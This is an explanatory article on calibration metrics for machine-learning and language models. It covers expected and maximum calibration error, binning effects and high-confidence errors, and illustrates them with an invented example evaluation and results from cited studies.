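# Measuring high-confidence errors: worst-case and tail calibration metrics

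## Confidence, correctness and the average calibration error

Many machine-learning models attach a number between 0 and 1 to each answer. This number, the model's confidence, should equal the probability that the answer is correct. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. If a model is calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives at confidence 0.8 are correct. Researchers usually summarize a model's calibration as an average over all the answers in a test. A model can do well on that average and still be wrong far too often on its highest-confidence answers, so other measures are used to detect these errors.

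When a calibrated model reports being 99% sure, it is wrong once in a hundred such answers. Real models can be far from this. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026), in *Jev in Medicine*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol 1,373 medical examination questions and asked for a probability on every answer option. The options it chose had a mean probability of 97.3%, but only 82.7% of them were correct. Keeping only the answers at 0.9 or higher raises accuracy only to 85.9%, because 93.2% of the answers were that confident. About one in seven of these confident answers was wrong. Roughly three quarters of the model's errors were on 277 trick questions, where the correct response was "None of the above" or "I don't know or cannot answer", but a user who sees "97%" next to an answer can't tell whether the question is one of these.

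### Where the number comes from

Researchers have several ways to get a confidence from a language model. The simplest is to prompt the model for an answer together with a probability, and take the stated number as its confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 15 frontier models, on a scale from 0 to 100. It works with any model, including commercial ones whose owners withhold the internal probabilities.

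A model's stated confidence need not behave like a probability, though. On multiple-choice questions with four options and only one right answer, the confidences for the four should add up to 100%. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports average totals above 100% for every method of eliciting confidence, and totals between roughly 198% and 315% when the model was rating answers presented as its own. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per question from three small open models. They found that most stated confidences fell on a few high values, with fewer than 5% of responses below 0.5, and that wrong answers also received high confidence.

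Token probabilities are the main alternative. A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each one a probability given the text before it. To score an answer of m tokens, researchers often take the geometric mean of the m probabilities (the m-th root of their product), which keeps long answers from scoring low merely because of their length. But these probabilities measure how likely the text is to come next, so a true answer with unusual wording can score badly. They also depend heavily on the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it, across five open models and four question sets. The mean token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

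Some newer systems, called decision models, return a probability for each option in a fixed list instead of generating text. Jev, which Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho compared with GPT-6 Sol, is a decision model.

Researchers can also ask the same question many times, with some randomness in the output, and use the share of samples that give the most common answer as the confidence. If 43 of 50 samples agree, the confidence is 0.86. This method needs no access to the model's internals, but it takes 50 runs instead of one, and a model can repeat the same mistake in all of them. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested the method on four-option graduate-level science questions. When at least 80% of the samples from OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time.

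What a model's confidence measures also depends on when the model is asked for it. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, point out that confidence given before the model reasons through a problem estimates its chance of solving that problem, while confidence given afterwards estimates the chance that its particular answer is correct, taking into account the reasoning behind it. The two can differ for the same question and both be correct as probabilities.

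The definitions below use only a number between 0 and 1 for each answer and a mark of right or wrong, so they work for any of these sources. But a result for one source may not hold for another. For example, good calibration of a model's token probabilities isn't evidence that the percentages it writes in its replies are well calibrated.

### Calibration and the reliability diagram

Written as a formula, a model is perfectly calibrated if

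P(answer is correct | confidence = c) = c, for every c from 0 to 1.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard illustration that of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. Calibration is therefore a property of groups of answers. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, points out that a single answer at confidence 0.7 is 0.3 away from the truth if it is right and 0.7 away if it is wrong, but ten answers at 0.7 are perfectly calibrated if seven of them are right.

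Confidence can take any value in the range, so a test rarely has enough answers at exactly 0.83 to compute an accuracy there. Researchers therefore sort the answers into bins, such as all those with confidence between 0.8 and 0.9, and compute the mean confidence and accuracy for each bin. The calibration gap is the mean confidence minus the accuracy. A positive gap is overconfidence and a negative gap is underconfidence.

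A reliability diagram plots these pairs, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A perfectly calibrated model has all its points on the diagonal, and points below it belong to overconfident bins. Lane advises placing each point at the mean confidence of its bin instead of the midpoint, because the answers may cluster towards one end of the bin. This matters most in the top bin, where a mean of 0.99 corresponds to an expected error rate of 1% and a midpoint of 0.95 to one of 5%. Guo and colleagues note that the diagram also doesn't show how many answers each bin holds, so a point near the top right corner may be based on a dozen answers or ten thousand.

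### The expected calibration error

A picture is awkward to put in a table of results, so most papers reduce it to one number. Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2014), in *Binary Classifier Calibration*, introduced the expected calibration error, or ECE, for predictions of yes-or-no outcomes, using ten bins. Guo and colleagues used it for the confidence of a neural network's chosen answer, which is how most work on language models uses it now. The formula is

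ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |conf_b − acc_b|,

where the sum runs over the bins, n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the number of answers in the whole test, and conf_b and acc_b are the mean confidence and the accuracy in the bin. In words: take the gap in each bin, drop its sign, multiply by the bin's share of all answers, and add up. Naeini and colleagues proposed a companion measure in the same paper, the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin.

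ECE ignores the sign of each bin's error, so an overconfident bin can't cancel out an underconfident one, but ECE also doesn't show the direction of the error. An ECE of 5 percentage points could come from a model that overstates its accuracy or from one that understates it. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports overconfidence separately, as mean confidence minus accuracy over a question set. The 11 models tested averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. The paper also puts answers with exactly 100% confidence in their own bin, so that they aren't mixed with answers at 91%.

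ECE is also only an estimate from a finite test set, so the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) prefers the name "estimated calibration error". A low ECE doesn't make the confidences useful, either. Finlay and colleagues observe that a model can look well calibrated if it reports its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, even though that confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

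### Confident errors are not always overconfidence

A high-confidence error is a wrong answer given with confidence above a stated threshold. Even a calibrated model must make some of these errors. If it gives 1,000 answers at confidence 0.99, about ten should be wrong. If none were, the model would be underconfident.

The promised error of a group of answers is one minus its mean confidence, which is the error rate the group would have if the model were calibrated. The model is overconfident on the group if its actual error rate is higher. For example, if 30 of 1,000 answers at 0.99 confidence are wrong, the promised error is 1%, or 10 errors, and the other 20 are excess.

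This means a count of confident errors can't settle whether a model is overconfident. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) gives such counts for several decision models. Jev made 15 errors in 877 answers at 0.90 confidence or higher, a rate of 1.71%. If the mean confidence of those answers was 0.95, the expected error rate was 5% and Jev was too cautious. If the mean was 0.995, the expected rate was 0.5% and Jev made more than three times as many errors as it should have. Solar Decide, another model in the same test, made 110 errors in 1,017 such answers, or 10.82%. This count is more informative because the expected error rate at 0.90 or higher is at most 10%. Solar Decide was overconfident unless nearly all of those answers had a confidence of about 0.90.

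A model that is well calibrated on average can still make many confident errors. GLiDE V1.2, the decision model presented in *GLiDE* (2026), has an ECE of 2.0%, the lowest among the ten highest-ranked models on its leaderboard. It gives 56% of its answers with confidence above 0.9, and 2.6% of those are wrong. On a million questions, that would be more than 14,000 confident errors, which may well be consistent with the model's stated confidence.

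The total number of confident errors still matters to someone who acts on the answers, because a wrong legal citation does the same damage whether or not the error rate matched the stated confidence. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested chatbots on legal cases and counted the share of all cases in which the output was wrong and the stated confidence was at least 9 out of 10. That share was 31.7% for Meta AI and 6.7% for ChatGPT running GPT-5.2. The paper rightly treats it as a measure of risk and not as an estimate of calibration, since it counts all the confident errors, while calibration depends on how far their number differs from what the stated confidence implies.

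The gap can also be large in the opposite direction. *EarthRecord* (2026), a test of AI agents on questions about land change in satellite imagery, has examples of both. On questions that required a map, Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a mean confidence of 0.91 and an accuracy of 66.1%. On questions whose answers the agents could compute from recorded variables, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a mean confidence of 0.71 and an accuracy of 94.2%. Over the whole test, a threshold of at least 0.9 confidence selects 89.1% of Gemini 3 Flash's runs, of which 84.9% were right. The same threshold selects only 1.9% of Opus 5.5's runs, all of which were right.

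### The example evaluation

Calibration measures are hard to compare across real tests, which differ in their questions, models and sources of confidence. We avoid this problem with an invented test in which a model answers 10,000 questions and its confidence takes only six values. Answers with the same confidence form a group, and each group serves as one bin.

| Confidence | Answers | Accuracy | Calibration gap (points) | Errors | Promised errors | Contribution to ECE (points) |
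|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1,000 | 0.56 | −1.0 | 440 | 450 | 0.10 |
| 0.65 | 1,500 | 0.65 | 0.0 | 525 | 525 | 0.00 |
| 0.75 | 2,500 | 0.76 | −1.0 | 600 | 625 | 0.25 |
| 0.85 | 3,000 | 0.85 | 0.0 | 450 | 450 | 0.00 |
| 0.95 | 1,600 | 0.94 | +1.0 | 96 | 80 | 0.16 |
| 0.995 | 400 | 0.90 | +9.5 | 40 | 2 | 0.38 |
| All | 10,000 | 0.785 | +0.2 | 2,151 | 2,132 | 0.89 |

The model gives 560 + 975 + 1,900 + 2,550 + 1,504 + 360 = 7,849 correct answers, an accuracy of 78.5%. Its mean confidence over the whole test is 78.7%, only 0.2 percentage points higher than its accuracy.

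For the ECE, two of the six groups drop out because their gap is zero. The other four contribute their gap times their share of the answers:

0.10 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 1.0 + 0.16 × 1.0 + 0.04 × 9.5 = 0.89,

or 0.9 percentage points after rounding. That is an excellent score, less than half of GLiDE's 2.0%. A reader who saw only the accuracy and the ECE would have every reason to take this model's confidence at face value.

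A user would be least inclined to check the 400 answers at 0.995. At that confidence we would expect 2 errors, but the model makes 40, or one in every ten answers.

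## Why the average can be small while confident answers are often wrong

The ECE in the example evaluation is calculated correctly. It is low because small groups get little weight, opposite errors within a bin cancel, and a one-point gap counts the same at every confidence level. The ECE also depends on which questions are in the test.

### Small groups have little weight

None of the terms in the ECE's sum is negative, so the bins in one region of the confidence scale can't add more than the whole ECE. If the region holds a share m of the answers and has an overall gap g, then

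m × |g| ≤ ECE, and therefore |g| ≤ ECE / m.

If the region contains both overconfident and underconfident bins, g is smaller still. The limit is reached when the model is perfectly calibrated everywhere else. For an ECE of 0.02, or 2 percentage points, it works out as follows:

| Share of answers in the region | Largest possible gap (points) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 |
| 20% | 10 |
| 10% | 20 |
| 4% | 50 |
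| 2% | 100 |

A model with this ECE could give 4% of its answers at confidence 0.99 and get only 49% of them right. If a confidence region holds 2% of the answers or fewer, this ECE is compatible with any accuracy there. In the example evaluation, the 400 answers at confidence 0.995 are 4% of the test, so an ECE of 0.89 points allows a gap of up to 22 points there, though the actual gap is 9.5 points. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) derives the same kind of limit for any interval of confidence from its cutoff calibration error, which is never larger than the ECE.

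Two models with the same ECE can pose very different risks. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) points out that an ECE of 0.05 could come from moderate errors at all levels of confidence, or from a small cluster of extremely overconfident wrong answers in an otherwise well-calibrated set. The second case is more dangerous in practice.

The cluster can be as small as one answer. In *Beyond ECE*, Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026) set aside one wrong answer from a test of N answers. They choose confidences for the others that match the accuracy in every bin, so all the gaps are zero. Then they put the wrong answer back with a confidence of 1 − δ, where δ is very small. The confidences in the top bin now add up to 1 − δ more than the number of correct answers in it. The gaps in the other bins are still zero, so the ECE is about (1 − δ)/N, which is less than 1/N.

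With 10,000 answers, one wrong answer given with confidence 1 − δ adds less than 0.01 percentage points to the average calibration error. That amount is almost the same whether δ is one in a hundred or one in a billion, even though a calibrated model would be wrong only once in a billion answers in the second case. The calibrated size ratio, which the same paper proposes as an alternative, grows without limit as δ shrinks.

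The average can stay small while confident answers are often wrong only if those answers are few, and for many language models they aren't. GPT-6 Sol gave 93.2% of its answers in the medical test with a confidence of 0.9 or higher. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, note that neural networks tend to make most of their predictions with high confidence, so one or two bins usually account for most of the ECE. Martin-Maroto and colleagues' objection that the ECE mostly reflects low-confidence answers, because the bins are fullest there, doesn't apply to models like these. If most answers are confident and many of them are wrong, the ECE is large. *MSQA* (2026) tested models on questions that require local cultural knowledge. Most of the models were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they reported more than 90% confidence, and the ECE was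 39.1 points for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 68.2 for Alibaba's Qwen3-Next.

*Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends the ECE for flagging models that are confidently wrong. That works in cases like *MSQA*, but the paper's example leaves out the weighting by each bin's share of the answers. In the example, a bin with a mean confidence of 0.92 and an accuracy of 0.75 contributes 0.17 to the ECE. It would contribute that much only if it held every answer in the test. If it held 4% of the answers, it would contribute 0.007.

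### Opposite errors cancel inside a bin

So far each group in the example evaluation has had its own bin. Studies often use ten bins of equal width instead, which puts the answers at 0.95 and 0.995 in the same bin. The merged bin has 2,000 answers with a mean confidence of 95.9% and an accuracy of 93.2%, a gap of 2.7 points. The ECE is still 0.89, because both groups are overconfident and their contributions add up. But the reliability diagram now shows both groups as a single dot 2.7 points below the diagonal, which hides the 9.5-point gap at 0.995.

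In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019) found a real case in an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. In the bin from 0.9 to 1, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 2.15 points. Yet only 50% of the predictions between 0.90 and 0.91 were correct, and fewer than 73% of those between 0.90 and 0.96. The bin's overall gap was small because most of its predictions were above 0.98, where confidence was close to accuracy. The researchers saw the low accuracy around 0.95 only when they used 50 bins instead of 10.

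The ECE itself is too low when a bin mixes overconfident and underconfident answers. Suppose the model in the example evaluation gets 1,558 of the 1,600 answers at 0.95 right, instead of 1,504. Its accuracy in that group is now about 97.4%, and it makes 42 errors, 38 fewer than the 80 its confidence implies. At 0.995 it still makes 40 errors where its confidence implies 2. The 38 extra errors in this group cancel the shortfall in the other, so the merged bin has a gap of exactly zero.

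| Accuracy at 0.95 | ECE, one bin per group (points) | ECE, ten equal bins (points) | Error rate at 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 0.89 | 0.89 | 10% |
| 97.4% | 1.11 | 0.35 | 10% |

The change looks like a large improvement in calibration with ten bins, but calibration is worse when measured with one bin per group, because the model is now underconfident at 0.95 by more than it was overconfident before. Nixon and colleagues warn that when comparing models, a lower ECE may reflect either better calibration or just more cancellation, and we can't tell which from the ECE alone.

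Binning can hide a large calibration error. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that for any set of bins and any model whose confidence varies continuously over the whole scale, there is some distribution of questions and answers for which the binned calibration error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49, on a scale from 0 to 1. In their construction, the model's confidence is too low half the time and too high half the time within each bin. They also proved that binning can never make the true error look larger, since averaging within a bin can cancel errors but can't create them. Ding and colleagues showed that the binned ECE equals the true ECE if and only if all the gaps within each bin have the same sign.

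Kumar and colleagues also measured the effect on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They adjusted a classifier's confidences to improve its calibration and then tested it on 25,000 images. With 15 bins its calibration error appeared to be about 0.02, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice as high. (Their main measure squares the gaps before averaging them, but the pattern was the same for the ECE.)

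These proofs are about exact error rates, which a finite test can only estimate. When a bin holds few answers, its accuracy differs from the true rate by chance, which tends to raise the ECE. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) finds that the binned estimate may be too low or too high. Using more bins reduces cancellation but leaves fewer answers in each.

### The same gap matters more at high confidence

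The ECE can understate a problem near certainty even without small groups or cancellation, because it measures gaps in percentage points. The table shows how a 5-point gap changes the error rate at different confidence levels.

| Confidence | Promised error | Actual error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 45% | 50% | 1.1 |
| 0.75 | 25% | 30% | 1.2 |
| 0.95 | 5% | 10% | 2 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 6% | 6 |

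If the groups are the same size, every row adds the same amount to the ECE. But a user who relies on an answer at 0.55 confidence already expects it to be wrong nearly half the time, while answers at 0.99 are wrong six times as often as the user expects. Martin-Maroto and colleagues therefore argue that a gap at confidence c should be judged relative to 1 − c, the expected error rate.

*TCE* (Matsubara, Tax and colleagues, 2023) makes the same argument about the other end of the scale, where models predict rare events such as fraud. If a model predicts 0.49 and the true rate is 0.50, the gap is 0.01. If it predicts 0.0001 and the true rate is 0.01, the gap is slightly smaller, at 0.0099, although the event happens 100 times as often as predicted. In the second case, the model is 99.99% confident that the event won't happen and is right 99% of the time. Even if it did this on every question,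 its ECE would be just under 1 percentage point.

In the example evaluation, the model makes 20 times as many errors as expected from its stated confidence on answers at 0.995 confidence, and slightly fewer than expected on answers at 0.75. Yet the answers at 0.995 contribute only about 1.5 times as much to the ECE as those at 0.75.

Some researchers square the gaps, which gives large ones more weight. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* does so because extremely poor calibration tends to be more harmful in applications. For the example evaluation, the square root of the weighted average of the squared gaps is 2.0 points, and the 400 answers at 0.995 contribute almost 90% of the sum under the root. Squaring helps here because those answers have a large gap in percentage points. It wouldn't distinguish the rows of the table above, which all have the same gap.

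Percentage points are still a reasonable unit when every error does the same damage, because a gap of 5 points means five extra errors per hundred answers at any confidence. The relative measure becomes important when people treat confident answers differently, for example by checking every answer below 0.9 and none above 0.99.

### The result depends on the questions

Finlay and colleagues describe a model that reports its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, which gives it an ECE of exactly zero. If its accuracy matched the example evaluation's, it would report 0.7849 every time, and all its answers would fall into one bin with no gap between confidence and accuracy. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) use this constant predictor in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* to show that calibration alone is not enough to test confidence estimates.

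This is a bigger problem for accurate models. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that when accuracy is high, a uniformly confident model can have a deceptively low ECE. For example, a model that reports 0.99 on every question and is right on 97% of them has an ECE of 2 points. It is wrong three times as often as its confidence implies, and users can't use its confidence to find the errors because it is the same for every answer.

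The constant model also shows why an ECE applies only to the set of questions it was measured on. If the questions get harder and accuracy falls to 60%, the model's confidence stays at 0.7849 and its ECE rises from zero to 18.5 points. Matta and colleagues stress that a model can be calibrated on a whole benchmark but badly miscalibrated on a topic or difficulty level within it.

Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval that lets them vary the difficulty while keeping the task the same. A model receives a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death, and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The true probabilities come from US life tables. For the 1-year range, the 11 models had an average confidence of 34.2%, but the actual probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range they were underconfident, with an average confidence of 80.5%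 when the actual probability was 92.0%. The models lowered their confidence on harder questions, but by much less than their accuracy fell.

An ECE can't be smaller than the overall difference between mean confidence and accuracy. Over the pooled answers, a test with only the 1-year range would therefore have an ECE of at least 24.6 points, and one with only the 20-year range at least 11.5. The two differences have opposite signs, so in a test with one 1-year question for every two 20-year questions, they would nearly cancel, and mean confidence would be within about half a point of accuracy.

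Results for the same model can vary just as widely between real tests. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), models filled gaps in proofs and rated their confidence on a five-level scale. At the top level, GPT-5.2's confidence and accuracy differed by only 0.8 points. In *MSQA*, the same model at its high setting had an ECE of 34.1 points, which was the best calibration of any model in that test. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is for a single confidence level and the second is an average, but nobody could have predicted the second from the first.

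The share of confident answers can also change. Suppose the model in the example evaluation were used on questions where it gave 40% of its answers a confidence of 0.995, instead of 4%. If accuracy in each group stayed the same, its ECE would rise from 0.9 to 4.1 points.

### What a low ECE does guarantee

The ECE can still serve its original purpose. According to Nixon and colleagues, it was meant to mirror the reliability diagram, and researchers want a single number so that they can easily compare methods. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) similarly argues that when the aim is to compare ECEs, it matters less that each may be too low. That is reasonable as long as cancellation affects each ECE to a similar degree.

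A stronger defence of the ECE comes from decision theory. Suppose a user accepts every answer whose confidence is at least some threshold t. Accepting a wrong answer gives a loss of t, and rejecting a right one gives a loss of 1 − t. Rossellini and colleagues prove that the user's average loss is at most the ECE plus the average loss of the best rule based on the same confidences. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) extends the guarantee to every decision with payoffs between 0 and 1, where the limit is twice the ECE.

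The real loss from acting on miscalibrated forecasts is often much smaller than the ECE. In Hu and Wu's example, a forecaster gives a 40% chance of rain on half the days and 60% on the others, but it rains on 20% of the first group and 80% of the second. The ECE is 0.2, but someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 50% loses nothing, because correcting the forecasts wouldn't change any of their decisions.

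These guarantees apply to the average loss over all answers, which grows in proportion to the payoffs. Suppose that acting on a right answer from the example evaluation gains 1 unit, acting on a wrong one loses 99, and ignoring an answer has no effect. Acting is worthwhile only if the answer is more than 99% likely to be right, so a user who trusts the model acts on the 400 answers at 0.995. If the model were calibrated, the user would gain 398 units and lose 198, for a net gain of 200. But only 360 of the answers are right, so the user gains 360 units and loses 3,960, for a net loss of 3,600.

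The user's loss of 3,600 units over 10,000 answers averages 0.36 units per answer. The payoffs span 100 units, so the average loss is 0.0036 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is well within Hu and Wu's limit of 0.0178, so the guarantee holds even with this loss. The guarantee applies to the true ECE, which may be higher than a binned estimate.

### Calibrated models make many confident errors too

Perfect calibration would remove only the errors beyond the rate that the stated confidence implies. A calibrated model that gives a million answers at 99% confidence is still wrong on about 10,000 of them, and at 99.9% confidence it is wrong on about 1,000.

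In the example evaluation, the model makes 136 errors on the 2,000 answers it gives with confidence 0.95 or 0.995. With the same confidences and perfect calibration, it would make 82. On a million questions of the same kind, these counts would be 13,600 and 8,200, so about 60% of the confident errors would remain even with perfect calibration.

Calibration can also improve while the number of errors stays the same. If developers lowered the reported confidence of the 400 most confident answers from 0.995 to 0.90, that group would be perfectly calibrated. The same 40 answers would still be wrong, but users would know to expect one error in ten instead of one in 200.

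## The largest gap over bins, thresholds and intervals

The ECE multiplies each gap by the group's share of the answers, so a small group of bad answers barely changes it. The simplest remedy is to leave out the share and report the largest gap. For the example evaluation, that gives 9.5 percentage points instead of 0.9. Researchers have taken this maximum over fixed bins, every threshold or every interval of confidence, and the choice greatly affects what the result can guarantee about the most confident answers.

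### The maximum calibration error

Naeini and colleagues defined the maximum calibration error, or MCE, alongside the ECE in 2014. They compare two numbers in each of ten bins: o_i, the fraction of outcomes that were positive, and e_i, the mean predicted probability. Then

MCE = max over all bins i of |o_i − e_i|.

For a model's confidence in its own answers, o_i is the accuracy in bin i and e_i is the mean confidence, so the MCE is the size of the largest calibration gap in any bin. On a reliability diagram, it is the greatest vertical distance between a point and the diagonal.

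Guo and colleagues treat the binned number as an estimate of a quantity that doesn't depend on bins:

max over c from 0 to 1 of |P(answer is correct | confidence = c) − c|.

They suggest the maximum gap for high-risk applications, where users need reliable confidences and developers may want to minimize the worst deviation. It is attractive because, unlike the ECE, it covers groups of any size. If it is 2 points, every set of answers selected by confidence has a gap of at most 2 points, so answers at 0.99 are right at least 97% of the time.

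Some decisions depend on a single part of the scale. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), which presents a system for auditing clinical risk models, gives the example of predicting deaths in hospital. Intensive-care teams use the predicted risk when deciding on transfers and discussing the goals of treatment with families. Good calibration elsewhere on the scale doesn't help a patient whose predicted risk falls in a badly calibrated bin.

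The binned MCE can be much smaller than the largest gap at any single confidence value, because each bin averages the gaps inside it. In the example evaluation, the MCE is 9.5 points when the answers at 0.995 have their own bin, but 2.7 points with ten equal bins, which merge them with the answers at 0.95. An MCE therefore means little unless the paper also reports the bins.

### Between the average and the maximum

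The ECE and the MCE are the two ends of a family of averages, known as power means. With w_b for the share of answers in bin b and g_b for its gap, the family is

M_p = (Σ w_b × |g_b|^p)^(1/p).

Setting p = 1 gives the ECE, and p = 2 gives the root-mean-square calibration error, the version with squared gaps from the previous section. As p grows, the largest gap dominates the sum, and M_p approaches the MCE.

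A higher p also gives a stronger guarantee about small groups. If a bin holds a share m of the answers and has a gap g, then m × |g|^p can't be more than the whole sum in the brackets, so

|g| ≤ M_p / m^(1/p).

For p = 1, this is the limit of ECE / m from the previous section. For p = 2, the share enters through its square root, and the MCE does not depend on the share. The table gives the values for the example evaluation in percentage points.

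| p | Measure | One bin per group | Largest gap this allows at 0.995 | Ten equal bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ECE | 0.89 | 22.3 | 0.89 |
| 2 | Root-mean-square error | 2.03 | 10.1 | 1.34 |
| 4 | (no common name) | 4.25 | 9.5 | 1.82 |
| ∞ | MCE | 9.5 | 9.5 | 2.7 |

The actual gap at 0.995 is 9.5 points. The root-mean-square error comes close to revealing it, while the ECE would allow a gap more than twice as large. These results depend on the bins, however, and with ten equal bins every measure in the family misses the gap.

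The University of Washington course note *Comparing Calibration Error Metrics* proves that the root-mean-square error is never smaller than the ECE. This holds because the average of squared values is never less than the square of the average value. Comparisons between papers need care because not all of them weight each bin by its share of the answers. *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues, 2022) defines a mean-square error that weights each bin by its width on the confidence scale. A bin from 0.99 to 1 would then have a weight of 1%, whether it held ten answers or most of the test.

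### What recalibration can guarantee

Naeini and colleagues used the MCE to prove that a simple method of recalibration works. The method, histogram binning, takes N predictions with known outcomes, sorts them into B bins of equal size and replaces every prediction in a bin with the fraction of positive outcomes there. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new predictions satisfy

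MCE ≤ √(2B log(2B/δ) / N),

where log is the natural logarithm. Each bin holds N/B outcomes, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, limits the chance that the observed rate in a bin is far from the true one. Adding up these chances over all the bins limits the chance that any of them is far off.

For B = 10, N = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is log 400 ≈ 5.99, and the bound is √(20 × 5.99 / 10,000) ≈ 0.11. So with probability at least 95%, no recalibrated prediction is off by more than about 11 percentage points. The proof uses a loosened form of Hoeffding's inequality, and the original form would halve the bound to about 5.5 percentage points.

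Even the halved bound is too loose to be useful near certainty. At a confidence of 0.99, a gap of 5.5 points means an error rate of 6.5% instead of 1%. Reducing the original bound to 1 point would take about 1.2 million predictions with known outcomes, or about 300,000 with the halved bound.

Actual results can be much better than the bound. On simulated data, Naeini and colleagues recalibrated a support vector machine, a common type of classifier, and its MCE fell from 0.35 to 0.04. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the predictions instead of using bins, only reduced the MCE to 0.32.

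Histogram binning can produce a low MCE while losing information about the most confident answers. In the example evaluation, the top bin would hold the 1,000 most confident answers: all 400 at 0.995 and 600 of those at 0.95. If those 600 are right 94% of the time, like the rest of their group, the method assigns a confidence of 0.924 to the whole bin. That number is correct for the bin as a whole, but no answer can now receive a higher confidence, and users can't distinguish the answers that are right 90% of the time from those that are right 94% of the time.

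### Where the worst bin misleads

The MCE doesn't show where the largest gap is or its direction. Suppose the model in the example evaluation got 66% of its answers at 0.55 confidence right, instead of 56%. It would then be underconfident by 11 points on those answers, and the MCE would rise from 9.5 to 11. If the developers then eliminated the gap at 0.995, the MCE would still be 11.

Real models can be this underconfident. On the *EarthRecord* questions that agents could answer by computation, Claude Opus 5.5's average confidence was 23 points below its accuracy. Its MCE there would be at least that large, because the largest gap in any bin cannot be smaller than the overall gap.

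Sparse bins are a more serious problem. If a bin holds five answers from a perfectly calibrated model, each with a confidence of 0.95, the chance that all five are right is 0.95^5, or about 77%. In the other 23% of cases, at least one answer is wrong, so the accuracy is at most 80% and the gap is at least 15 points. The MCE is the largest gap in any bin, so one sparse bin can determine the result for a test with thousands of answers.

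Using more bins makes this worse. Splitting a bin in two never lowers the MCE, because at least one half has a gap at least as large as the original. In the extreme case, each answer has its own bin, and the gap for a wrong answer is its confidence. The MCE for the example evaluation would then be 99.5 points, because at least one answer at 0.995 is wrong. A perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences would get the same score about 87% of the time.

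*Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) gives the strength of a test for a small average error ε, relative to the noise, as roughly nε²/√(2N) for n answers in N bins. If the bins are made narrower so that there are 100 times as many, a test needs ten times as many answers to detect the same error.

When the MCE mostly reflects noise, it also tends to come from the middle of the scale rather than from high-confidence answers, because the outcome of a single answer is least predictable when its probability is close to one half. If the model in the example evaluation were perfectly calibrated, the standard error of its measured accuracy would be 1.6 points in the group at 0.55 and 0.35 points in the group at 0.995, even though the group at 0.55 has more answers.

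Noise probably explains part of the large MCE values in *KAISEN*. Roy and colleagues computed the MCE and the ECE for 1,248 groups of synthetic patients, defined by attributes such as income and race, with ten bins for each group. The mean MCE was 0.341, about five times the mean ECE. The rank correlation between the two measures across attributes was 0.65, compared with 0.96 between two versions of the ECE with different bins.

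Roy and colleagues conclude that predictions in the worst part of the probability range are badly wrong even where the average looks acceptable. But half of their groups had at most about 300 patients, or around 30 per bin, and their formula counts every bin with at least one patient. A bin holding one patient with a predicted risk of 0.65 has a gap of either 0.35 or 0.65, however good the model is. Judging how much of the 0.341 is real requires an estimate of what a calibrated model would score on the same groups.

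Some researchers leave the MCE out for this reason. In *Socrates Loss*, Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues (2026) present a method for training calibrated classifiers. They agree that the worst deviation often matters more than the average in high-stakes applications, but don't report the MCE because sparse bins and rare events can make it unstable or misleading. *h-calibration* (2025) also omits the MCE, on the grounds that it uses a single bin of limited and variable size and ignores most of the predictions.

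### Repairing the worst-bin measure

Each of these problems has an obvious fix. The table gives the results, in percentage points, of applying four of these fixes to the example evaluation. The last column uses the altered version, in which the model is right on 66% of the answers it gives with 0.55 confidence.

| Measure | One bin per group | Ten equal bins | Altered version, one bin per group |
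|---|---|---|---|
| MCE | 9.5 | 2.7 | 11.0 |
| Overconfident bins only | 9.5 | 2.7 | 9.5 |
| Bins above 0.9 only | 9.5 | 2.7 | 9.5 |
| Bins with at least 500 answers | 1.0 | 2.7 | 11.0 |
| Gap multiplied by share of answers | 0.38 | 0.54 | 1.10 |

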